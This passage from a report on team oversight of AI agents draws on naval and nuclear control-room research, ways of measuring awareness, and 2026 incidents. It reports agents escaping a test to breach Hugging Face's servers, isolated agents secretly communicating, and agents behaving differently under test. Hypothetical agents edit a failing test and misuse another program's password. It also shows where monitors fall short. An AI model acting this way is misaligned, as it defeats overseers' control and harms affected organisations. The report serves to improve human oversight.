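None of these teams were overseeing AI, but night-shift reviewers could practise the same skill, since their colleagues also make mistakes that others can see. The lead could announce that she will sometimes make a harmless wrong decision on purpose, such as approving, in a practice copy of the software, a change that breaks an obvious rule. In the debrief, the team would work out whether anyone noticed, whether they thought it mattered, and whether they said anything, because a better dashboard would not help if people noticed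 the mistake and nobody spoke.

### When speaking up may cost someone a job

Correction depends on whether the person who notices a problem is willing to mention it. When people oversee AI, the problem may embarrass their employer or delay a product. A reviewer who has working monitors and the authority to object may still keep quiet if she thinks she will be fired for speaking up.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised this concern publicly, after the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and later alleged a pattern of misconduct, without giving specific reasons.

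Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He says OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had been given that access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and had reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes of doing so. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

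In their letter, the three worry mainly that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or disagree openly, because nobody knows any longer what is allowed. OpenAI rejects their account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

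Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and the dispute is not evidence about how well any team at OpenAI performs. The letter describes its writers' fears but doesn't measure whether their colleagues have stopped speaking up. The writers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but that had not happened by mid-November, when the company named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

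The researchers also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help whichever side is right, because a company with real secrets to protect needs them as much as an employee who wants to report a danger. The night shift's company could write down whom a reviewer may tell about a failed monitor, which details she must leave out, and who will answer her questions during the night if she isn't sure.

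## How displays shape what a team believes in common

A reviewer can correct a colleague only if she notices something the colleague has missed, and on the night shift, whether she notices depends largely on the screens. Designers usually ask whether one person can read and use a screen. When several people supervise the same system, the screens also determine what everyone can see at once, what only one role can see, whose actions others can see, and what people have to say aloud because no screen shows it.

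On the Palau, everyone at the chart table could see the pencil lines, but only the bearing operator could see the landmark, so he had to call out the bearing. On the night shift, the lead and the payments reviewer can both see the green square for agent 112, but they can't see that the accounts reviewer has had the agent's log open for ten minutes. Unless he mentions it, the lead may ask someone else to read the same log. If nobody had opened it, she might assume that somebody had.

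### What Navy teams forgot

The Navy research programme that developed team training after the Vincennes shootdown also built new displays. In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Susan Hutchins and Kowalski (1993) first recorded what went wrong with the existing ones. In ten pilot sessions in a simulated combat information center, observers counted 148 errors. In 33 of them the team lost the overall picture, and in 21 it failed to act on a message from one of its members. In one scenario, people repeatedly gave the number of a neutral aircraft when they meant one they had declared hostile.

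Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe similar lapses. Officers remembered track 7003 as 7033, or a climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first judgment of a contact throughout the scenario, whatever they learned later.

The existing consoles made these mistakes easy because they showed only the current numbers, and people had to remember the earlier ones. An officer who reads "9,000 feet" has to recall the previous reading to know whether the aircraft is climbing. The new displays presented data the ship already had in a form that required people to remember less.

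One panel plotted a contact's altitude against its distance from the ship and kept the whole path on the screen. An approaching airliner that had just taken off would leave a line rising towards the ship. The panel replayed this history whenever an officer selected the contact, and it showed the weapon ranges of both the contact and the ship. A small arrow beside the altitude figure showed whether the contact was climbing, level or descending. The large screens on the Vincennes had not shown altitude.

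Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a contact, the unknowns, and the assumptions the assessment required. For example, someone who calls an aircraft a threat may be assuming that it carries a weapon. Seeing that assumption listed, the captain might think of sending a friendly aircraft to look. The designers expected officers to use this panel less often than the altitude plot, because an earlier analysis had found that officers mostly judged a situation by matching it to a familiar pattern and built an explanation from the evidence in only about 12% of cases.

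### Eight teams with and without the new displays

Morrison and colleagues tested the displays with eight expert Navy teams, concentrating on the captain and the tactical action officer. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays alone and two with the new displays added, for a total of 32 runs, in an order varied to balance out the effects of practice. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many contacts in a short time, many of them hard to identify.

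At set moments, the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the new displays named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams with the new displays were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, but they didn't issue more warnings or point their weapons radar at more contacts. The researchers suggest that these teams were calmer about contacts that posed no threat, but the displays may also have made no difference to those decisions.

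The teams also talked less, mainly because they exchanged less basic sensor data. About a fifth of all messages were attempts to clear something up, and the displays changed which questions people asked. They asked less about speed, altitude and identity, which the new screens showed. They asked as often as before where a contact was on the map, because the map was on a separate system, and whether a contact had responded to a warning, because no screen showed that. This pattern is better evidence of the displays' effect than the overall drop in talk, since the questions people asked less often were the ones the new screens answered.

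The results are fairly fragile. The drop in sensor-data messages only just reached statistical significance, in a test that appears to treat eight teams as 16 comparisons, even though two results from the same team aren't fully independent. The researchers lacked the resources to test each panel separately, so nobody knows how much the altitude history or the evidence panel contributed. Officers rated both highly, and they rated the whole system 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness. But they used an earlier version than the one the paper describes. It included a panel comparing contacts with known threats, which the designers later dropped because officers disliked it.

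High ratings can also hide practical problems. Schmorrow (1998), in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*, tested the later version against three goals. It met the goal for user satisfaction, and every participant said they enjoyed working with it, but it missed the goals for ease of use and for completing 90% of tasks.

The experiment provides little evidence about the rest of the team. Johnston, Paris and Smith planned a follow-up with teams of six, described in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. Only the captain and the tactical action officer would have the new displays, and the other four would keep their old consoles. An identification supervisor with an old console couldn't know that the captain already had an altitude history, and might interrupt him to report it. The plan partly dealt with this by replaying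 the new displays to the whole team in the debrief, so that everyone would learn what the two senior officers could see.

### Putting the submarine crew in one room

British submarines traditionally have a separate sound room because sonar operators once had to listen in silence. The operators detect ships and estimate their speeds. Target motion analysts in the control room use those estimates to work out where each ship is going. An estimate passes from the sonar operator to the sonar controller, then to the operations officer, then to the analyst. *Optimising the design and functionality of submarine control rooms* (Roberts, Stanton and Parnell, 2019) found that an estimate could take more than 15 minutes to reach the analyst if the people in between were busy.

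In *Better Together?*, Stanton and Roberts rebuilt a simulator so that the sonar operators sat beside the analysts and could talk to them directly. A crew of nine serving submariners worked through three scenarios, each in an easier and a harder version. The researchers then removed one sonar operator and one analyst and ran the scenarios again. The table shows how many tasks the crew completed, such as detecting a ship or refining an estimate of its course.

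| Scenario | Two rooms, nine people | One room, nine people | One room, seven people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to periscope depth, easier | 37 | 37 | 31 |
| Return to periscope depth, demanding | 50 | 77 | 44 |
| Work close to shore, easier | 70 | 88 | 71 |
| Work close to shore, demanding | 88 | 94 | 95 |
| Tracking a ship, easier | 82 | 71 | 69 |
| Tracking a ship, demanding | 80 | 108 | 65 |

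These figures are sums of the individual task counts, and they don't always match the totals Stanton and Roberts print. The largest discrepancy is in the demanding scenario close to shore, where they give 70 for the old layout and 94 for the new one. The individual counts for the old layout add up to 88, so most of that improvement disappears. The gains in the other two demanding scenarios remain large.

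The new seating probably helped, but the study tested only one crew, and eight of its nine members had already done the same scenarios in the old layout, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The crew could also have completed more tasks without having a more accurate picture of the surrounding ships. Roberts and colleagues provide better support, because they ran each layout with ten teams of eight, mostly trained novices, and also found that teams completed significantly more tasks when the operators sat together.

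In two of the three demanding scenarios, the crew completed fewer tasks with two people removed than it had in the old layout. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) reports a more favourable result from elsewhere, in which redesigned Navy consoles let an air-defence team perform better with two or three fewer people. A company that saves staff this way also has fewer people who might notice a colleague's mistake.

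In another layout, the crew sat in a ring facing inwards, with copies of their screens turned towards the officer of the watch, who directs the submarine. Roberts and colleagues found that the officer spoke much less but still received plenty of information. He could see everyone's face and screen from one place, so he didn't have to ask what they were doing. Large shared displays also made it easier to match a sonar contact with one seen through the periscope.

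*The quest for the ring* (2021) tested the ring with a crew of serving submariners, who completed more tasks than a similar crew in the old layout. Communication among them also increased, and this counted as a benefit of the new seating, although in the Navy experiment fewer messages had counted as a benefit of the new displays. Stanton and Roberts also interpreted mentions of the Nimitz, a ship the crews had to track, in opposite ways. They took more mentions by the crew in the shared room as a sign that information was flowing better, but when the crew in the ring mentioned the ship less, the researchers concluded that tracking it had become easier. Either reading may be right, but we can't tell from the amount of talk without also checking what people knew.

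### Nuclear operators at their own screens

The control rooms of older nuclear plants had large wall panels with knobs and buttons. To change something, an operator usually had to stand at the right part of the panel, where colleagues could see what he was about to do. In newer control rooms, an operator can control several systems from one desk, and the same mouse movement might open a valve or just change the page.

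*Comparison of mutual awareness in analog vs digital control rooms* concludes from earlier research and expert interviews that operators at personal workstations concentrate on their own screens and interact less with the rest of the crew. Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald (2024) describe the same concern about crews who can no longer see one another's work in *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays*. These sources show that the problem is well known in the industry, but they don't measure how much operators' knowledge of one another's work declined.

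Computerised emergency procedures at Beznau, a Swiss nuclear plant, removed a reason for the crew to talk. With paper procedures, the shift supervisor had to ask the operators for each temperature or pressure that the next step required. Everyone heard the question and the answer, so they knew roughly where he was in the procedure. The computerised procedures gave him the numbers directly. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces*, which describes crews training on a simulator, this reduced the crews' workload and they liked it. It also freed the operators to study the alarms and form their own view of the plant.

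The utility changed the crew's roles to take advantage of this. After a reactor shutdown, the supervisor worked through the procedures while the operators assessed the plant separately, using different information. The crew could then catch an error in the procedure or in the supervisor's understanding of events, but only if the operators told him when their view differed from his. The procedure had required them to speak under the old system, but now they had to decide when to do so.

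Many plants have added a large overview display on the wall. It is meant to counter the "keyhole" effect, in which a workstation shows one part of the plant in detail and hides the rest (Braseth and Fernandes, 2024). Fernandes and colleagues tested two such displays with 25 licensed operators, who answered questions about the state of a simulated plant using the overview, their workstation screens or both. The operators answered 90% of the questions correctly in the first study and 86% in the second. The type of display made no significant difference to accuracy or speed in either study.

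The second overview used different colour codes from the workstations, and accuracy was lowest when operators had both. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that the inconsistency confused people, but the difference could also be chance. More importantly, the operators answered individually. An overview display could help a crew notice that two members disagree about the plant, even if it doesn't help either of them look up a number, and this experiment could not have detected that benefit.

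### The same mistake in nine places

A shared display can quickly lead a team to the same belief, which is dangerous when the display is wrong. On the USS Vincennes, the mistaken label "F-14" reached the whole command group as soon as one operator typed it.

Suppose the lead and two reviewers must each judge whether an agent is safe. If they use three separate sources, each independently wrong 10% of the time, they will disagree in 27% of cases and all be wrong together in 0.1%. If the company replaces these sources with one shared screen that is wrong only 2% of the time, each person is wrong far less often and the disagreements disappear. But all three are wrong together in 2% of cases, 20 times as often as before, and no one sees conflicting information that would give them a reason to object.

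The company could keep the common screen and have one reviewer also check a separate source that is wrong 10% of the time. The screen and the separate source would then both be wrong in only 0.2% of cases. They would conflict in about 12%, and most of those conflicts would be false alarms because the separate source is less reliable. The team has to be willing to spend time on them, since the separate source won't help if the team gets used to ignoring the reviewer who checks it.

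This suggests sharing some information with everyone and deliberately keeping other information separate. Everyone on the night shift needs the same version of an order to freeze changes, because differing versions would cause confusion. A judgment that an agent is behaving normally is safer if at least one person has reached it from different evidence than the rest of the team.

### A display for the night shift

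A strip at the top of all nine screens could show the orders in force, who is on duty, who holds the halt control and which monitors are down. Below it, each reviewer would see the 25 agents assigned to them, and the lead would see how many requests of each kind are waiting. When someone questions an agent, the system would open a panel that everyone can read. For agent 57, which started copying customer records at three in the morning, it might look like this at ten past:

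| Item | What the panel shows | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| State and trend | 4,000 records copied in ten minutes, and the rate is rising | Nobody has to remember the earlier figure |
| Sources and their age | List of changed files, 40 seconds old; agent's own summary, 8 minutes old | The two may conflict, and the newer one comes from outside the agent |
| Being examined by | Search reviewer, access log, for 4 minutes | Colleagues can't otherwise see what he is doing |
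| Monitors down | Alert for unusual copying, since 02:30 | Its silence means nothing tonight |
| Current assessment | "Normal data move", entered by the lead | People know whose judgment it is |
| Evidence against | The scheduled move ended at two; the agent used another program's password | Facts that one reviewer knows reach the others |
| Unknown | Who asked for the new folder | Someone can be sent to find out |
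| Action taken | None; the agent is still running | Nobody has to ask whether a colleague has paused it |

Several of these items come from the Navy displays. Morrison and colleagues showed the age of an alert instead of the time it occurred, because officers wanted the age and otherwise had to work it out. They also greyed out older information. The last row fills a gap in the version they tested, which left teams asking one another what had already been done. The row for failed monitors comes from the Gettysburg, where the operators' screens looked the same whether or not the identification equipment was working.

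The "Being examined by" entry should disappear after a few minutes unless the reviewer renews it, because a log can stay open on a screen long after its reader has gone back to other work. The entry may also encourage social loafing, as visible verdicts did in some of Cymek's studies. The panel should therefore show that the search reviewer is looking at the agent but hide his conclusion from anyone doing a second check until that person has recorded their own. For the same reason, it should hide the lead's assessment while reviewers enter their facts.

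The evidence panel's usefulness depends on what people enter. The company could have an AI system fill it in, but an AI-written summary may leave out the decisive fact, and then all nine people would miss it. Each entry should link to the original record and name the person or program that added it. An empty "Evidence against" row should show whether somebody has looked and found nothing or nobody has looked yet.

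If a reviewer needs 90 seconds to fill in a panel, five panels an hour will take a third of the 22.5 minutes she has left after answering requests. The shift can't fill in panels for 200 agents, so it should reserve them for agents that somebody has questioned and for the riskiest changes.

### How it compares with work on AI oversight

Recent work on AI oversight supports parts of this design but hasn't tested it. Lou and colleagues (2025) warn that AI output may cater to people's expectations, which is a reason to show the agent's own account separately from other records. Under Gaube and colleagues' 2026 template, the organisation writes down roles and decision thresholds in advance. The strip and the panel would show who currently fills those roles, which a document written months earlier can't do when the lead is on a break.

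Gaube and colleagues also point out that any display with one panel per agent can hide faults that become visible only when a person looks at many outputs together. If sixty agents each borrowed a password once, for example, each case could look like a minor lapse to the reviewer who saw it. The lead's screen should therefore group similar events across all 200 agents, much as Waymo's alert for dark traffic signals does. Waymo added that alert after a power cut, when it knew what to look for, but the night shift would have to choose its groups before it knew which faults would occur. The lead also needs a way to search all the logs for something that only one reviewer has noticed.

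## How a team's awareness is measured

Reviewers can like a new display without knowing any more about their agents, so the company has to measure what the shift knows to find out whether the display helps. Researchers have no agreed way of doing this. Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, notes that new systems often have to maintain or improve their operators' awareness, but that testers have no single standard measure of it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, lists 38 tools for measuring it.

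The tools differ partly because researchers disagree about where a team's awareness is. Endsley looks for it in each member's mind, and in what members share when they need the same information, so she asks people questions. Stanton and Salmon look for it in the network of people and tools, so they map the information that passes through it. Nancy Cooke and Jamie Gorman regard a team's thinking as something its members do together, so they make something go wrong and record how the team responds.

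### The dispute over where awareness lies

Stanton and Salmon object that a set of individual scores leaves out the connections the system depends on. A reviewer who can look up a fact in two seconds has little reason to memorise it, so she will fail a test that hides her screens. Stanton and Salmon also expect team members to understand the situation differently, so they consider a single list of correct answers misleading. Sidney Dekker, who helped reconstruct the grounding of the Royal Majesty, adds that if awareness belongs to individuals, investigators can blame an accident on whoever "lost" awareness.

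In a 2015 exchange with her critics, Endsley argued that information in a database becomes awareness only when somebody knows it. On the USS Vincennes, for example, the ship's computer had the airliner's correct altitude, but the officer who needed it didn't look. Stanton and Salmon would still ask why nobody used the information on the display, though they don't claim that a display is aware in the way a person is.

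Cooke and Gorman also reject adding up individual scores, because three well-informed people make a poor team if they don't tell one another what they know. But good coordination doesn't prove that a team understands the situation. The crew of the John S. McCain, for example, sent sailors to the emergency steering station to deal with a breakdown that hadn't occurred.

Endsley's questions seem the best place to start for AI oversight, because whoever decides whether to stop an agent must know certain facts at that moment. If the answers show that someone didn't know one of these facts, a map of the network can help explain why.

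### Stopping a simulation to ask questions

Endsley's method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), requires a simulation or a practice session. Researchers first analyse each job to find out what the person doing it must notice, understand and foresee, then write questions about those things. They run a realistic scenario and stop it without warning at a random moment. The screens go blank and each team member answers the questions alone. A reviewer supervising AI agents might be asked which of them has changed a test and which will next need her attention. After a minute or two the scenario continues. Researchers later compare the answers with the simulator's record and with the judgment of experts who knew the whole situation.

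*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends at least two or three stops in each scenario, three to six minutes apart, with ten to fifteen questions at each.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running while a researcher asks one question at a time and records how long the participant takes to answer correctly. Because the screens stay on, a participant who knows where to look can do nearly as well as one who remembers. This addresses Stanton and Salmon's objection. However, a slow answer may only mean that the participant was busy.

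In 85.5% of 152 studies, SAGAT detected the difference in awareness that researchers expected, and SPAM did so in 64%. Stopping the scenario, as SAGAT does, did not harm performance or add to workload in any of the 11 studies that measured these effects, while SPAM's questions harmed performance or added to workload in six of 15. These figures come from reviews by Endsley, who invented SAGAT, although many other researchers ran the studies. Journals may also be less likely to publish a study in which the test found no difference. A question can also change what people do next. A reviewer who has just been asked which agent changed a test will probably watch for changed tests afterwards.

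Self-ratings are much easier to collect. After the task, members rate how well they understood the situation, and researchers can combine the ratings into a team score. Most studies have found no significant correlation between these ratings and SAGAT scores. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness higher. Someone who is confident but wrong may therefore give a high rating, as the officer on the Vincennes who shouted that the airliner was descending probably would have.

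### Following messages and planting obstacles

Researchers map a network by recording what people say and which tools they consult, and noting who sent what information to whom. They draw every person and tool as a point and every transfer as a line. Salmon and Stanton also map the information itself, linking related facts and marking who used each one at each stage.

On the night of the refund error, the map would have lines from the notice system to the lead and seven reviewers, but none to the payments reviewer. An investigator could see this gap without questioning anybody. However, the map doesn't show whether the information was true. On a map of the Vincennes's combat information center, the mistaken identification "F-14" would reach almost every station, and the crew would look well informed.

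Gorman, Cooke and Winner proposed the obstacle test in 2006. Researchers introduce a problem that no single team member can fully perceive, such as a broken voice link between two people flying a simulated drone. They record who notices part of it directly, who hears about it from a colleague, whether the members put the parts together, who acts, and whether the action solves the problem. A good response only has to involve the people whose information or authority the team needs.

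The night shift could try this in a practice copy of its software. Suppose an accounts agent merges customer records that look like duplicates, and a payments agent then refunds the merged customers twice. The accounts reviewer sees ordinary merges and the payments reviewer sees a rise in refunds, which could be ordinary too. An observer might write down the following:

- 02:10: The payments reviewer notices the rise.
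- 02:13: She tells the lead, who asks whether anyone has changed customer records.
- 02:15: The accounts reviewer mentions the merges.
- 02:16: Both reviewers pause their agents.

If the lead hadn't asked, both reviewers might have gone on working. Each could have scored full marks on questions at 02:12 about their own agents, because each knew what those agents were doing. The drawback of testing with obstacles is that a team will recognise one it has met before, so the company needs a new one for every test.

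### Three people and ten facts

Suppose the company stops a practice session at half past two and questions the lead, the payments reviewer and the search reviewer. It has chosen ten facts, and each person answers questions only about the ones their role requires them to know.

| Question | Correct answer | Lead | Payments reviewer | Search reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a freeze on releases? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
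| Does it cover changes already in the queue? | Yes | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | Yes |
| Who holds the halt control? | Accounts reviewer | Accounts reviewer | Accounts reviewer | Lead (wrong) |
| Is the payments dashboard up to date? | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Not required |
| Which payments agent edited a failing test? | 112 | Not required | 112 | Not required |
| How many refund changes await approval? | 3 | Not required | 5 (wrong) | Not required |
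| Which search agent is using old data? | 140 | Not required | Not required | 140 |
| Which search agent is stuck? | 131 | Not required | Not required | 131 |
| Will the four o'clock release be late? | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Do the faults in search and accounts have one cause? | Yes | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| **Score** | | **4 of 6 (67%)** | **3 of 6 (50%)** | **5 of 6 (83%)** |

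The average score is 67% and the weakest member's score is 50%. The weakest score is closer to Endsley's definition of team awareness. The average lets the search reviewer's good score make up for the payments reviewer's poor one, although his knowledge of search agents won't help her with refunds.

The company measures agreement by comparing how two people answered the questions relevant to both. The lead and the payments reviewer share the first four questions and their answers all matched, so their agreement is 100%. But two of those shared answers are wrong. Both people think that changes already in the queue may go live and that the payments dashboard is working, so neither is likely to correct the other.

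The lead and the search reviewer also share four questions, but they agree on only two, or 50%. Each is right about three, and at least one of them is right about every question. If they talked, they would discover that they disagree about the freeze and the halt control, and could look up the answers. A company that measured only agreement would worry more about this pair than about the lead and the payments reviewer.

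The theories also lead to different scores. The payments reviewer could count the waiting refund changes in a few seconds if her screen were on. If the company gives her credit for that, her score rises to 67% and the average to 72%. It can't give her similar credit for the broken dashboard, because looking at it misleads her.

The scores also weight all facts equally, so knowing the number of waiting changes counts as much as knowing about the freeze. The company could instead name a few critical facts and report separately whether everyone who needs them has them.

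### Do the scores predict performance?

In *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) pooled research on team cognition, which is how knowledge is organised and spread among a team's members. After a correction for unreliable measurement, team cognition had a correlation of 0.35 with performance, accounting for about 12% of the variation in performance. If both measures are normally distributed, about 61% of teams above the median in cognition are also above it in performance.

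The correlation with performance was 0.39 for shared mental models and 0.29 for knowing who knows what. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, a 2010 analysis of 65 studies by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, had found the opposite order, with 0.32 for shared mental models and 0.44 for knowing who knows what. The ranking changed when the number of studies roughly doubled, so it may change again.

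The correlation also varies with the type of team. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) reports a range from 0.22 to 0.42, with 0.41 for teams that depend heavily on outsiders, as the night shift depends on the database engineers and the day shift. It reports the same average of 0.35, but apparently from nearly the same studies, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure.

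To measure shared mental models, researchers may ask team members to rate statements about the task, or to judge how closely pairs of ideas are related, such as "failing test" and "pause the agent". The second method shows how each member organises the ideas, which researchers can then compare across the team. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, found across 23 studies that both kinds of measure predicted performance, but only measures of how knowledge was organised predicted how well members worked together.

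Information sharing among team members seems to matter at least as much. Grote and Kozlowski (2023), in *Teamwork doesn't just happen*, give its correlation with team performance as 0.42. That figure comes from a separate set of studies, so the comparison is only rough.

The evidence is weaker for awareness of the current situation. Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers, using ten measures of awareness, and found an average correlation with performance of 0.26. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. The researchers concluded that raising people's awareness may not meaningfully improve their performance.

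Bakdash's average is a better guide than Endsley's review, which sounds more favourable because it cites 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. The National Academies, whose committee Endsley chaired, also cite five studies in which team awareness predicted team performance and four in which shared awareness did. These counts don't show how often the prediction failed or how strong it was. Despite the low average, awareness could still be essential on the rare occasions when the agents make a serious mistake.

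### People, AI agents and mixed teams

Members' opinions of their team can be a poor guide to its results. In *Who/What is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) had teams of three run the emergency services of a fictional city. One member handled the police, one the fire service and one hazardous materials, and they had to send the right vehicles to each incident, often in a set order. Ten teams had three people, ten had two people and an AI, ten had one person and two AIs, and ten had three AIs. Each team played five rounds of five minutes. The AI had trained on 200,000 simulated runs and could not use the team's chat.

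The all-AI teams scored highest. The mixed teams scored about 17% lower, but roughly twice as high as the all-human teams. Afterwards, the human members rated how well their team shared knowledge, trusted one another and interacted. The all-human teams gave themselves the highest ratings despite performing worst, with 74.8 points out of 100, compared with 43.8 and 43 for the two kinds of mixed team.

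The AI raised a team's score because it was good at the game, and it probably lowered the ratings because it couldn't talk, since one of the statements people rated was that their teammates showed effective listening skills. This doesn't mean that thinking well of one's team makes it perform worse. Researchers would have to compare all-human teams with one another to find out whether ratings predict their results, but the main analysis combined all three kinds of team that included people.

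McNeese and colleagues also measured team awareness, scoring whether the right vehicles arrived in the right order and close together. Like Cooke and Gorman's approach, this measures what the team does and can be applied to a team with no people. The all-AI and mixed teams did about equally well, and the all-human teams did worse. But the performance score also depended on when the right vehicles arrived, so the two scores were almost certain to agree. The study also used the AI as a teammate, and nobody had the job of overseeing it.

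Later reviews have not strengthened the case for self-ratings. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) still recommends SAGAT as the best-supported method, but acknowledges that much of the evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

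### Planted faults on a working shift

A working night shift is harder to stop for questions than a simulation. The company could pause all 200 agents while the reviewers answer, but some might be in the middle of a repair. Planting known faults among the agents' real changes would be safer, with a separate system to stop any of those faults that the reviewers approve.

Suppose the company plants 20 faults in a month and records each step, as in an obstacle test. Somebody notices 18 of them. The person who can stop the change hears about 12 of those and stops 11 in time, so the shift has stopped 55% of the faults. Six of the nine it failed to stop were faults that somebody noticed but didn't pass on. If the company looked only at the 55%, it might train people to spot faults better, although they already spot 90%.

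Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate. If the shift notices 18 of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Even if it notices all 20, it might still miss up to about 14% of such faults. The company also has to count how many good changes the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would stop every planted fault.

Planted faults can only resemble problems that somebody has already thought of. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, or pay closer attention in a month when they expect them. A fault in a single change also won't test whether the shift can notice a pattern that builds up slowly across 60 agents. A team can also pass many tests and keep a false belief that none of them covers. The lead and the payments reviewer could stop 20 planted faults in the search software and still wrongly believe the payments dashboard is working.

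The company could look for such beliefs by asking each person alone, at the end of the shift, what the freeze covered and which monitors were down, for example, and checking the answers against the records. But by then some people will have forgotten what they believed at half past two, and others will have learned the right answer.

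## What changes when the supervised system is an AI agent

An AI agent may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a ship's radar measures altitude the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A company that watches its agents in a practice session therefore can't be sure they will do the same during real work. Agents also differ from radars and autopilots in how many of them one team supervises, how fast they finish their work, and how much of what people know about that work comes from the agents themselves.

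Most research on overseeing AI agents leaves out teams of human supervisors. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) limits its theory to one person in charge because its analysis of responsibility doesn't extend easily to several people who share the job. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 papers on human-AI teams into five types and questions whether findings about one type apply to another. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work instead of in artificial checking tasks. Some of the most useful evidence therefore comes from incidents in 2026.

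### More runs than people can read

In March 2026, OpenAI described using one of its own models to monitor the coding agents its staff work with. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that the monitor had screened tens of millions of runs in five months. None triggered the most severe alert, while about 1,000 triggered a moderate alert that a person had to review. Many of those came from deliberate tests.

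If there were 20 million runs, reading them all at five minutes each would have kept about 1,900 people busy full time. Reading the 1,000 alerts at that pace would have taken about 83 hours. The monitor makes the work possible, but it also determines which runs people see. If the runs include 100 serious faults and the monitor flags 60 of them, even perfect reviewers would stop only 60, no matter how many were hired. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention, and calls for clear rules on when an agent must pause and ask a person.

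Even a correct alert may come too late. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the monitor graded each run within 30 minutes of its completion. On the night shift, agent 57 copied 4,000 customer records in ten minutes. At that rate, it could copy 12,000 in half an hour. OpenAI's customer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done.

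Speed was one obstacle when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, but the company also missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July, 11 days after that alert, and its peak to 11–13 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a plan to centralise and strengthen its incident response, which should at least make it clearer who has to act on an alert.

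The investigation also showed how much material people have to review after an incident. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI over six days. If all three worked eight hours a day, they had a combined seven minutes or so per agent.

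The Next Web argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have discovered their agents' breakouts only through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. One of those audits covered 141,006 of Anthropic's test runs. The claim seems slightly overstated, since an automated tool did pick up suspicious activity in the alert of 27 June. Part of the failure was in how people handled the warning, much as on the USS Gettysburg, where calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

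### Approving for hours on end

People who supervise agents often have to approve the agents' next steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper connects this to an older problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

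People who know the work well take similar shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who made that second assumption would have missed that Agent 112, on the night shift, had edited a failing test. The shortcut is reasonable when time is short, but it fails when the agent has altered the evidence.

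Which errors a person can catch also depends on when the agent asks for approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan can't catch an error in one of its detailed steps. If an agent asks to "tidy up duplicate customer records", a reviewer can judge whether tonight is a good time for that, but she can't tell from the request that the agent will treat two people with the same name as one customer.

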